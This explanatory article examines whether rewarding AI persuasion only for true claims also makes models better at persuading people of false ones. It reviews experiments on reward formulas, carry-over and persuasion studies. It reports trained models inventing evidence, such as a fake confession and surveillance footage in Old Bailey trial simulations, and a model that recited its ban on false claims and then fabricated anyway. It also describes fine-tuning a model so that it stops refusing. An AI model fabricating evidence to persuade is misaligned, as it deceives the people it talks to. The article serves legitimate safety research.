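# Whether Rewarding AI Persuasion Only for True Claims Also Makes It Better at Persuading People of False Ones

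## What a truth-conditioned persuasion reward is, and what could carry over to false claims

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what someone believes or does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue a case, answer objections and supply evidence in conversation, and developers can train them to do it better. The simplest way is to reward a model during training whenever a listener believes a claim more strongly after talking with it, but this rewards the model for persuading people of false claims as well as true ones. A *truth-conditioned persuasion reward* is meant to avoid this by rewarding the model only when it moves a listener's belief toward an established truth.

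Rewarding persuasion only when the claim is true could produce a useful model, one that can talk a patient out of a mistaken fear or a student out of a wrong proof. But arguing well may be largely one skill, whatever the claim. If so, a model trained to argue only for truths will also get better at arguing for falsehoods, and anyone who can instruct it, retrain it or remove its safeguards could use it to do that. Whether this happens, and how much, is an empirical question that needs to be stated carefully.

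### How a training episode works

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and drawing one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm of this kind, takes the average over the responses to that one prompt. Suppose four attempts to persuade the same listener earn 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.2, so the model becomes more likely to write responses like the one that earned 0.5 and less likely to write responses like those that earned 0.0 or 0.1. The calculation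 doesn't depend on why an attempt scored well, so a clearer explanation, a well-timed concession and a confident tone all become more probable if they tend to come with high scores.

In a persuasion episode, the model in training tries to persuade a listener, usually a second model that does not change. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built their episodes from criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The persuader plays the prosecutor and the listener plays a juror. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror replies and reports a probability of convicting. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror started at 10%, a hundred training steps raised one small model's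 average shift from 49 percentage points to 86, out of a possible 90. The prosecutor always argues for conviction, whether or not the defendant did it. This is an *outcome-only reward*, which depends on how far the listener's belief moves toward an assigned position, regardless of whether that position is true or which arguments the persuader uses.

The reward uses the change in the listener's belief rather than the final belief because rewarding the final belief would credit the persuader for agreement the listener already had, as Liu, Shen and colleagues point out in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026). Within a GRPO group the choice makes no difference, since every attempt starts from the same belief and the starting value cancels out. It matters when comparing different listeners or claims.

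A model listener is cheaper than human participants, but it may not change its mind as they do. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small persuader against one fixed listener model, with a reward that depended only on the listener's final stance on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, the average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 of a scale point. Against a listener model from another developer, not used in training, it rose from 1.34 to 1.67, so the persuader had learned more than how to exploit one listener's weaknesses. Persuading people is a harder test. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments about belief change with human outcomes and found only slight agreement: the models gave more weight to topical overlap and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Cheng and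 You did ask 45 people to check 149 transcripts, and they judged the listener's updates broadly reasonable, but that doesn't show that the same arguments would have changed their own minds.

To make the reward truth-conditioned, the developer gives each claim a truth label, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The labels have to come from questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, quiz items or questions about settled facts. Experiments that reward a model for convincing a judge only when its answer is correct use the same kind of material. Labeling mistakes are directly harmful because the model is rewarded for spreading any false claim labeled 1.

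### Three ways to write the reward

Write y for the truth label, m0 for the listener's belief in the claim before the conversation and mT for the belief after it, both between 0 and 1. There are at least three natural formulas:

- gated: R = y(mT − m0)
- signed: R = (2y − 1)(mT − m0)
- error reduction: R = |y − m0| − |y − mT|

The gated form multiplies the belief shift by the label, so that a false claim always yields zero. In the signed form the multiplier is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. Error reduction measures how far the listener stood from the truth before the conversation and subtracts how far away the listener stands afterwards. Take a listener who moves from 40% to 70%, once on a true claim and once on a false one:

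| Form of reward | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | +0.30 | 0 |
| Signed | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Error reduction | 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |

The signed and error-reduction forms agree here, as they always do when the label is 0 or 1. They can differ when the label lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the best evidence puts a claim at 60%. Moving the listener from 40% to 70% reduces the error by 0.1, while moving the same listener from 40% to 90% increases it by 0.1, so the error-reduction form penalises overselling. The signed form, with y = 0.6, rewards the larger move more, giving it 0.10 compared with 0.06 for the smaller one.

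In the gated form, the reward on a false claim is zero whatever the persuader writes. Four attempts at a false claim all score zero, so none beats the average and the algorithm does not reinforce any of them. Gated training therefore gives the model no practice in arguing for false claims, but it does not penalise the model for doing so either. If the trained model is better on the *false side*, meaning at arguing for an incorrect claim, the improvement must be a by-product of practice on the *true side*.

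What the model learns from the signed reward depends on the prompt. If the prompt tells it to argue for a false claim, persuading the listener lowers the reward. The attempts that score best are those that fail or backfire, so the model may learn to decline, argue weakly or switch sides. But if the prompt only asks it to discuss the claim with the listener, the model learns to argue against the claim, which is the same as arguing for its true negation. If the listener's belief in the claim is m, their belief in the negation is 1 − m. When belief in a false claim falls from 70% to 40%, belief in its negation rises from 30% to 60%. The negation has the label 1, so its gated reward is 0.30, equal to the signed reward for the original claim. In this sense, experiments in which models talk people out of conspiracy theories are cases of persuasion toward true claims, even if their transcripts contain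 many false claims.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closely related to the error-reduction form, but with the sign reversed. This measure, "belief misalignment", is the listener's distance from the truth after a dialogue minus the distance before it, summed over a set of facts and divided by the number of the speaker's utterances. In one task, a seller talks to a house buyer about five features of a property. A model trained to keep belief misalignment low had a score of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model. It also scored lower on success at the selling task, 0.40 against 0.53, though both figures had wide spreads. This is good evidence that a reward tied to the truth can change how a model treats listeners when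 nobody has told it to deceive them. It does not show how well the same model would deceive on instruction. The paper reports that test only for off-the-shelf models.

### Capability, disposition and elicitation

A model's *capability* is what it can achieve when it tries, measured with the best available means of getting it to try. Its *disposition*, which much of the literature calls "propensity", is what it tends to do in ordinary use, including whether it refuses. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their framework, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. For example, they expect a system with high communication skill and little tendency to manipulate to do worse at persuasion tasks because it lacks the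 inclination. Similarly, a model that refuses to argue that vaccines cause autism may be able to argue it well.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Its nine studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, while others talked to one that had a hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The results suggest that we cannot infer a model's ability to mislead from how many misleading things it writes. A training log that looks truthful would therefore be weak evidence that the model's ability to persuade people of false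 claims had not changed.

*Elicitation* means prompting or training a model so that a test shows what it can do. Methods range from plain instructions, rewording and role-play to further training on examples of the desired behaviour. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) explains that one successful prompt proves a model has a capability, but a failed prompt may only have been the wrong one. (A soft prompt is a string of numbers, tuned with the same mathematics as training, that replaces words in the model's input.) In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models left supernatural and other non-causal explanations out of their answers under standard prompts, but produced them in 80 to 87% of cases when explicitly asked. The paper treats those figures as descriptive tallies rather than precise measurements, which seems right, but they are enough to show that a model may be able to produce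 something it ordinarily leaves out.

The same problem affects direct measures of skill at arguing for false claims. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a known fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and asks the persuader to convince a listener model of a wrong alternative. It defines persuasion capability as the share of cases in which the listener then gives the wrong answer. A persuader that refuses to argue scores as badly as one that tries and fails, so the share measures capability only if every persuader makes a real attempt.

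### Carry-over

*Carry-over* is the gain in false-side persuasion that true-side training causes, divided by the gain it causes on the true side. Writing T and F for the average belief shift on the true and false sides, with 0 for before training and 1 for after:

carry-over = (F1 − F0) / (T1 − T0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training increases how far a model moves listeners toward true claims from 10 points to 14, and toward false claims from 10 points to 12. The carry-over is the 2-point gain on false claims divided by the 4-point gain on true claims, or 0.5.

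The attempt rate, the share of conversations in which the model tries to persuade as instructed, can distort this calculation. Suppose the trained model moves listeners 12 points whenever it argues for a falsehood, but now refuses half the time, and refusals have no effect on listeners. Its average falls to 6 points, so the false side appears to have lost 4 points and the carry-over comes out at −1, even though the model has become more persuasive when it tries. The drop reflects the model's reduced willingness to argue for falsehoods, and someone who got around the refusals would recover the full 12 points. Measuring carry-over in capability therefore requires comparing the two models with equally strong elicitation on both.

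Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar ratio in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, which asked whether models trained on mathematics also improve at other tasks. Their "Transferability Index" divides the average gain on the other tasks by the average gain in mathematics, each taken relative to the starting score. Relative and absolute gains give the same ratio when the starting scores are equal, but the ratios can differ a good deal when they aren't. If the false side in the example had gone from 5 points to 7, the absolute carry-over would still be 0.5, but both sides would have grown by 40% and the relative carry-over would be 1. This matters because the same persuader may well start out weaker on the false side. A carry-over figure is also hard to interpret without the two gains behind it, because the ratio can become extremely large. One model in the paper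 scored 741.5%, largely because its gain in mathematics was small and a single outside benchmark had started from a very low score.

If the carry-over is close to 1, truth-conditioned training teaches the same skills as general persuasion training, but the model practises them only on true claims. A developer worried about misuse should then treat the model much like one that was trained with an outcome-only reward and became equally better at persuading people of true claims. That would not mean the model will spread falsehoods, which depends on its disposition.

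If the carry-over is partial, some of what the model learned works for any claim and some works only for true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides a hint of such a split. Model persuaders defending a true position used mathematics and general principles more, while those defending a false one made more false and misleading statements and more often acknowledged the other person's view. Training a model to argue for true claims presumably gives it more practice in the mathematics. The danger of a partial carry-over depends on its size and on how persuasive the model already was.

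If nothing carried over, the whole gain would depend on the claims being true, and the training would not add to the risk from false persuasion. The model would still keep the ability to persuade people of false claims that it had before training, which is 10 points in the invented example.

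## Which persuasive skills work whether or not the claim is true

How much carries over to false claims depends on which skills the training strengthens. The candidates fall roughly into three groups.

### Sorting the skills

Many persuasive skills, such as ordering points well, sounding confident and working out what is really bothering the listener, help whether or not the claim is true. So does making many specific, factual-sounding claims, if the listener can't check them during the conversation. If training strengthened only skills like these, the carry-over from true claims to false ones should be close to 1, perhaps a little lower because false claims provoke more objections that have no good answer.

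Finding real evidence that survives checking is different, because it depends on the claim being true. In mathematics, any proof of a wrong answer must contain a bad step, so practice at writing valid proofs should be almost no help in defending wrong answers. But outside mathematics, most false claims have some true facts that seem to support them. Someone arguing that vaccines cause autism can truthfully say that autism diagnoses rose over the same decades as the number of childhood vaccines. Using true statements to create a false impression is called *paltering*, and a model that has become better at finding relevant facts would probably palter better too. The carry-over from true claims to false ones should therefore be small but not zero.

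Other skills are useful mainly for persuading people of false claims, such as *fabrication* (presenting invented evidence as real) and steering the listener away from a flaw in the argument. A model trained on true claims has less need for these skills. But an invented statistic can also make a true claim more persuasive, and rewarding persuasion whenever the claim is true would not penalise it. If a model did learn to fabricate, the carry-over could exceed 1, because invented evidence helps more when there is no real evidence than when there is plenty.

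If the gains from different skills add up, the overall carry-over is the average of each skill's carry-over, weighted by that skill's share of the true-side gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training adds 4 points on the true side. Clearer structure and better answers to objections add 3 of them, with a carry-over of 1, and better use of real evidence adds the other 1, with a carry-over of 0.2. The false side then gains 3.2 points, so the overall carry-over is 0.8. The carry-over for each skill is a guess, but experiments can show how a model's messages change when someone optimises it for persuasion.

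### What optimising for persuasion changed in a model's messages

The fullest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 19 models, including several of the most advanced of early 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, or 76,977 participants when people who took part more than once are counted each time. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

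Political stances like these have no truth label, so the training could not depend on truth. The researchers optimised for persuasion alone, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjusted the models' weights to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In reward modelling, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's belief would move. The persuader then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Reward modelling on its own left the persuader's weights unchanged, so it only selected among replies the model could already write, whereas reinforcement learning would make the high-scoring replies more probable. Both reward modelling and reinforcement learning favour replies that change beliefs, so the selected replies are a reasonable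 guide to what a persuasion reward would strengthen.

Reward modelling raised the average persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 percentage points, from a base of 7.3. Fine-tuning added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9 with reward modelling, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The paper's headline figure, that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, probably comes from this result. The commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points from a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies may have been too alike for selection to make much difference.

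The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts, including ones based on storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted participants' views by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant, or training it on such information, added less than half a point on average.

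The best predictor of persuasion was *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims the model made in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. If listeners can't check the claims, producing many of them works whether or not they are true, so this result suggests that much of the skill a model gains from being rewarded for true persuasion would carry over to false claims.

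Still, the number of claims can't fully explain the Llama models' 2.32-point gain from reward modelling. Reward modelling added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points. The rest may have come from better-chosen facts, better answers to objections or something else, and these could carry over to false claims to different degrees. Conversation itself also seems to help. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points more. Some of that advantage probably comes from answering objections, but a conversation also leaves room for more claims.

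### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Fine-tuning did increase persuasion in a smaller experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They started from an existing version edited to refuse less often. It still refused to make text more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy web pages, after which it complied. Next they fine-tuned it on claims paired with persuasive arguments. Finally they used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim and raises the probability of the more persuasive one relative to the other.

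The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts from one version of the model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The texts covered ten divisive questions, such as statehood for Washington, DC, and the average changes in agreement were:

| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training, then persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
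| The same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning improved on conspiracy training alone by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but statistically significant difference. The gain was largest among people who initially agreed least with the positions. Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Dalmiere and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasiveness can be trained independently of a model's ideological leanings. That would support a high carry-over, but their design can't establish it. Every model with persuasive training had first gone through conspiracy training, and none of the questions had a settled true answer. Some of the gain may also have come from the models relearning how to write an argument after training on web pages. Oddly, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text despite a persuasive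 prompt and personal information about each reader, whereas GPT-4o's short messages moved British participants by about 6 points. The study was not preregistered, and its statistical checks showed that the effect of training varied with people's initial attitudes, which violates an assumption of the main analysis.

The two experiments used different baselines, which may be why they seem to disagree about which kind of training works. Hackenburg and colleagues compared fine-tuning with models trained on ordinary conversation, while the baseline in the smaller experiment had been trained to write conspiracy pages. The smaller experiment also drew its preference pairs from the same dataset as its fine-tuning examples, so the model had little new to learn in the last stage. The results suggest that the training method and data matter a good deal, but they are weak evidence about whether reinforcement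 learning on true claims would build general persuasive skill. Fine-tuning can also change a model's disposition. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that training on benign persuasion data made a model more likely to persuade without being asked, including on harmful topics.

### Whether trained skill works on new listeners

The small persuader that Cheng and You trained also improved against a listener it had not met in training, but it gained much less against a second new one. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and an older relative called PPO. The gains in three-round conversations, in points on the seven-point scale, were:

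| Listener | Gain with PPO | Gain with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, used in training | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mistral, new | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, new | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The persuader improved most against Mistral, which was also the easiest of the three listeners to persuade from the start. Against Qwen, the improvement was about a third of the original, and the persuader did slightly worse on claims from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView than it had before training. The persuader also improved on average against all three listeners when it could send only one message. Both larger and smaller models relied mostly on appeals to evidence, credibility and the impact of a decision.

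Liu and colleagues trained a more recent persuader against Qwen3-14B, which it persuaded 52% of the time. It also did well with new listeners, persuading GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, more than any of the untrained, prompted persuaders in the comparison. According to readings of the listener model's internal state during the conversation, both the trained and untrained persuaders made the listener feel heard, but only the trained one made it more open to the proposal. Turning rapport into openness looks like a skill that works whether or not the claim is true, though all this evidence comes from model listeners.

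### The argument that evidence favours the truth

The best reason to expect little of the skill to carry over to false claims is that persuasion often works by giving people evidence, and true claims have more of it. A model rewarded for persuading people of true claims would learn to find and present that evidence, but it would have less to find when arguing for a false one.

The theory behind Cheng and You's experiment makes this argument precise. In *Bayesian persuasion*, developed by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a persuader chooses in advance how to reveal information, and the listener knows that choice and updates correctly. The listener's average belief afterwards must then equal the belief they began with. With m0 and mT again standing for the listener's belief before and after:

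m0 × (average mT when the claim is true) + (1 − m0) × (average mT when it is false) = m0

Because the listener updates correctly, 70% of the claims they end up believing with 70% confidence are true. High final beliefs are therefore more common for true claims than for false ones, and the average final belief in a false claim can't be higher than m0.

Suppose a persuader argues for 100 claims, 40 of them true, and a listener initially gives each claim a 40% chance of being true. The persuader can make a convincing case for all 40 true claims and for 30 of the 60 false ones. A listener who knows this should give a claim with a convincing case a 40/70, or 57%, chance of being true, and reject any claim with a feeble case. The listener's belief in true claims then rises by 17 points, while average belief in false claims falls by 11 points, to about 29%. If the persuader improves until it can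 make a convincing case for every false claim too, the listener learns nothing from a convincing case, and belief in every claim stays at 40%. A listener who knows how often the persuader can make a convincing case for true and false claims therefore cannot be misled on average, however good the persuader gets at skills that work whether or not a claim is true.

Real listeners don't know how a persuader selects its arguments, and they don't seem to discount for its skill nearly enough. In the Levers experiments, models moved participants' attitudes to policies an average of 9.4 points toward whatever stance the researchers had assigned. The theory is about factual beliefs, so it doesn't strictly apply here, but listeners who fully allowed for one-sided advocacy would not move so reliably in the advocate's direction.

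Training against imperfect listeners can also produce a stronger persuader. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared persuaders trained against ideal Bayesian listeners with persuaders trained against a mixture of listener types. Both were tested on simulated listeners with a realistic spread of errors in how they weigh old beliefs against new information. Training on the mixture raised the average belief change from 0.26 to 0.44 for a Llama persuader and from 0.20 to 0.34 for a Qwen one, but lowered it slightly for a Mistral one, from 0.42 to 0.39. For two of the three models, part of the skill seems to be adapting to how listeners actually reason, which could help with false claims as much as true ones.

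### Did accuracy make the models more persuasive?

If people respond to evidence because it is sound, more accurate persuaders should do better. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, with a correlation of 0.84. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims accurate, meaning above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate:

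| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 405B to fabricate, compared with the ordinary information prompt | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

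The information prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training moved participants by 15.9 points, with the models making 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, the models made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

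The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model trying to produce many facts quickly may just make more mistakes. To separate these possibilities, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate. This didn't make it more persuasive, so they lean toward inaccuracy being a by-product. The result is evidence against a large benefit from fabrication, because its p-value of 0.157 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points, or about half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, that would add only about 0.15 points to the persuasive effect. So the test is little help in judging how persuasive a model could be if it invented most of its evidence.

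A second analysis used all the conditions to predict persuasion from the number of inaccurate claims and the total number of claims. With the total held fixed, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so the coefficient on inaccurate claims measures how much better a false claim persuades than a true one. It was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments, so false claims had no clear advantage. But the argument from evidence depends on false claims being less persuasive than true ones, and this result doesn't show that.

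In one comparison, the researchers gave open models the same conversational training, and the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. The larger models presumably knew more, but they were also better writers, so it's hard to say how much accuracy helped them persuade. The pattern didn't hold among commercial models, where GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, a much larger model released more than two years later.

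The results count against the strong version of the argument from evidence, in which persuasion depends on evidence that would survive checking. Participants were swayed by large numbers of claims even when a large minority of them were wrong. But the results do not refute a weaker version of the argument. Political issues usually have real evidence on both sides, and even in the most persuasive condition 70% of the claims were accurate. A persuader defending a false factual claim would run out of honest support sooner and have to rely more on fabrication or on true statements chosen to mislead.

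The listener's ability to check claims should matter too. Someone who can verify every step of a proof, or search for each source, is closer to the theory's ideal listener, so the carry-over should be lower with them than with someone who has to judge an argument by how it sounds. A nine-minute conversation with a chatbot gives most people little chance to look anything up. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but that figure combines accurate and inaccurate conversations, so it doesn't show whether the effect of false evidence fades faster.

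## Why rewarding true conclusions does not by itself produce honest arguments

A truth label covers only the claim the model argues for, not the studies, figures and witnesses it cites. A model that convinces someone of a true claim with a made-up study therefore gets as much reward as one that uses a real study, and more than one whose honest argument is less convincing. A developer could label every claim correctly and still train a model to fabricate evidence.

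### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

The same gap exists when developers train models to solve mathematics problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes *outcome rewards*, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct, from *process rewards*, which score each step of the reasoning. Outcome rewards are easy to provide because the developer only needs an answer key, but they also reward correct answers reached by bad reasoning. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answering a physics question about pairs of magnets said the first pair attracted each other when the picture showed them repelling, but still chose the right option. An outcome reward would have made the model more likely to repeat that mistake.

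Whether this is a mistake in the reward depends on what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, notes that if the aim is valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. By the same standard, if the aim is honest persuasion, every reward for a true claim backed by an invented study is a false positive, even when the claim is correctly labeled as true.

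Rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that it learns to reason well, even though good reasoning usually leads to correct answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 reasoning tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model. They measured whether the model's answer depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changed. They also measured whether a second model could reach the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. After training with an outcome reward, the first measure had fallen on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other tasks, the model did about as well when the researchers trained it to answer without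 any reasoning, so better reasoning would have earned little extra reward. Adding a reward for the two measures fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

The problem is probably worse in persuasion than in mathematics. A mathematics model can write poor reasoning and still get the answer right, so an outcome reward may leave the reasoning unchanged. In persuasion, the reward depends on how the argument affects the listener, so training directly changes the argument to favour whatever the listener finds convincing, whether or not it is sound.

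### A true claim with weak evidence

Take the claim that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis. It is true as far as anyone can tell, but the evidence is thin: a handful of small studies that found no link. Suppose a listener gives the claim a 40% chance of being true, and the model makes four attempts at persuasion. Two describe the small studies honestly. The other two cite an invented trial that followed 12,000 people for twenty years. With made-up numbers for the results:

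| Attempt | Listener's final belief | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Honest | 54% | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Invented trial | 66% | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| Invented trial | 70% | 0.30 | +0.10 |

The claim is true, so the gated, signed and error-reduction rewards are the same here. GRPO makes the invented trial more likely and the honest descriptions less likely, even though the honest attempts also moved the listener toward the truth. If there were strong real evidence, an honest attempt might do as well as a fabricated one, and GRPO would no longer favor fabrication. So a truth-conditioned reward encourages fabrication mainly when the true claim is hard to support or the listener is hard to convince, and when the listener can't check.

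What the model learns from these attempts would also help it argue for false claims. To argue that knuckle cracking *does* cause arthritis, it could describe the same invented trial and reverse the result. It couldn't do that with the real studies, because they found no link. A signed reward would punish the model for persuading people of the false claim, but it would not discourage the model from inventing a trial to support the true one.

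### What the Old Bailey prosecutors learned

Wei and colleagues studied what happens when a reward depends only on the listener. Their historical trials are well suited to counting fabrications because each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. Any witness or document not on the list is invented, whereas in most debates it is hard to tell whether a surprising fact is invented or merely obscure.

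The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and kept 100 for testing. They trained two small models as prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played either a neutral or a stubborn juror. The neutral juror started at a 50% probability of guilt, while the stubborn juror started at 10% and demanded overwhelming proof. The reward was the shift in the juror's belief plus a small formatting bonus. The researchers prompted the prosecutor to maximise the probability of conviction but also to be honest about what it presented.

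Against the stubborn juror, the 8B model's average belief shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 in 100 training steps, ending level with the 4B model, which had started at 0.49. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The researchers also looked for 42 persuasion tactics and classed 11 as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts, such as by giving false information or misrepresenting real evidence. The other seven put improper pressure on the juror, such as by dictating what probability the juror should hold. The number of different misaligned tactics per case rose by more than 25%. After training against the neutral juror, the 4B prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases, compared with nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. This fits the idea that fabrication helps most when the listener is hard to convince.

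In one theft case, the trained 4B prosecutor invented evidence to answer the juror's doubts. Two men had invited a sailor home, and a constable later found the sailor's missing clothes under a bed in a back room. The prosecutor's first speech relied mostly on this evidence and raised the juror's estimate of guilt from 10% to 45%. The juror replied that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second speech, the prosecutor claimed to have a confession in one defendant's handwriting and footage from a surveillance camera in a pub, although the trials in the collection ended in 1913. Working out what a listener still needs is also useful in honest persuasion, but here the model used that skill to decide what to invent.

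The researchers also tested the prosecutors in two settings they had not used in training, as a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Both tasks come from Abdulhai and colleagues' study of deceptive dialogue. The trained models fabricated substantially more than they had before training, and the 8B model's number of fabrications more than doubled. This is some evidence that fabrication can carry over from one kind of claim to another, though it does not isolate carryover from true claims to false ones.

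To find out which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. They calculated how each tactic correlated with the juror's final belief after removing average differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, dictating the juror's belief and false information had some of the largest positive correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener a reference point from which to judge later information) also had positive correlations. These correlations can't prove that a tactic changed the juror's belief, but they suggest that the prosecutors could have earned more reward through either honest or dishonest tactics, and the reward gave them no reason to prefer the honest ones.

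### Did the models know they were fabricating?

An AI prosecutor that invents a confession might know that it is lying, or it might have lost track of the evidence. To find out which, the researchers collected fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end, then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. They either asked directly, showing it the case and the evidence, or put it back in the middle of the trial and had the judge interrupt with the question.

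Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false. Yet when tested on the same set of claims, the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on. They also made more mistakes when questioned in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was deliberate deception and some was hallucination, in which a model treats an invention as real.

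A model trained on true claims may lose track of which of its evidence is real. It may then fabricate evidence without being told to deceive anyone, and asking it to be honest may not help much. But one of the attempted remedies showed that losing track in this way was not the main cause of the fabrication.

### Guidance, penalties and fabrication detection

The mildest remedy was a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, it reduced the number of misaligned tactics per case by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations in which the auditor, the model that checked for tactics, had found no misaligned tactics. The reductions were 19% and 27% when the conversations came from the model itself, and 45% and 16% when they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

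These gains faded once training rewarded only the belief shift. The models quickly returned to the forbidden tactics, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer than the others at the same stage. Rules in a prompt evidently do little to prevent such tactics when training rewards them. In an assault case from 1849, the 4B model listed the rules in its private reasoning, including a ban on false claims. It then planned to present a letter from the victim's secretary that was not in the evidence, and did so.

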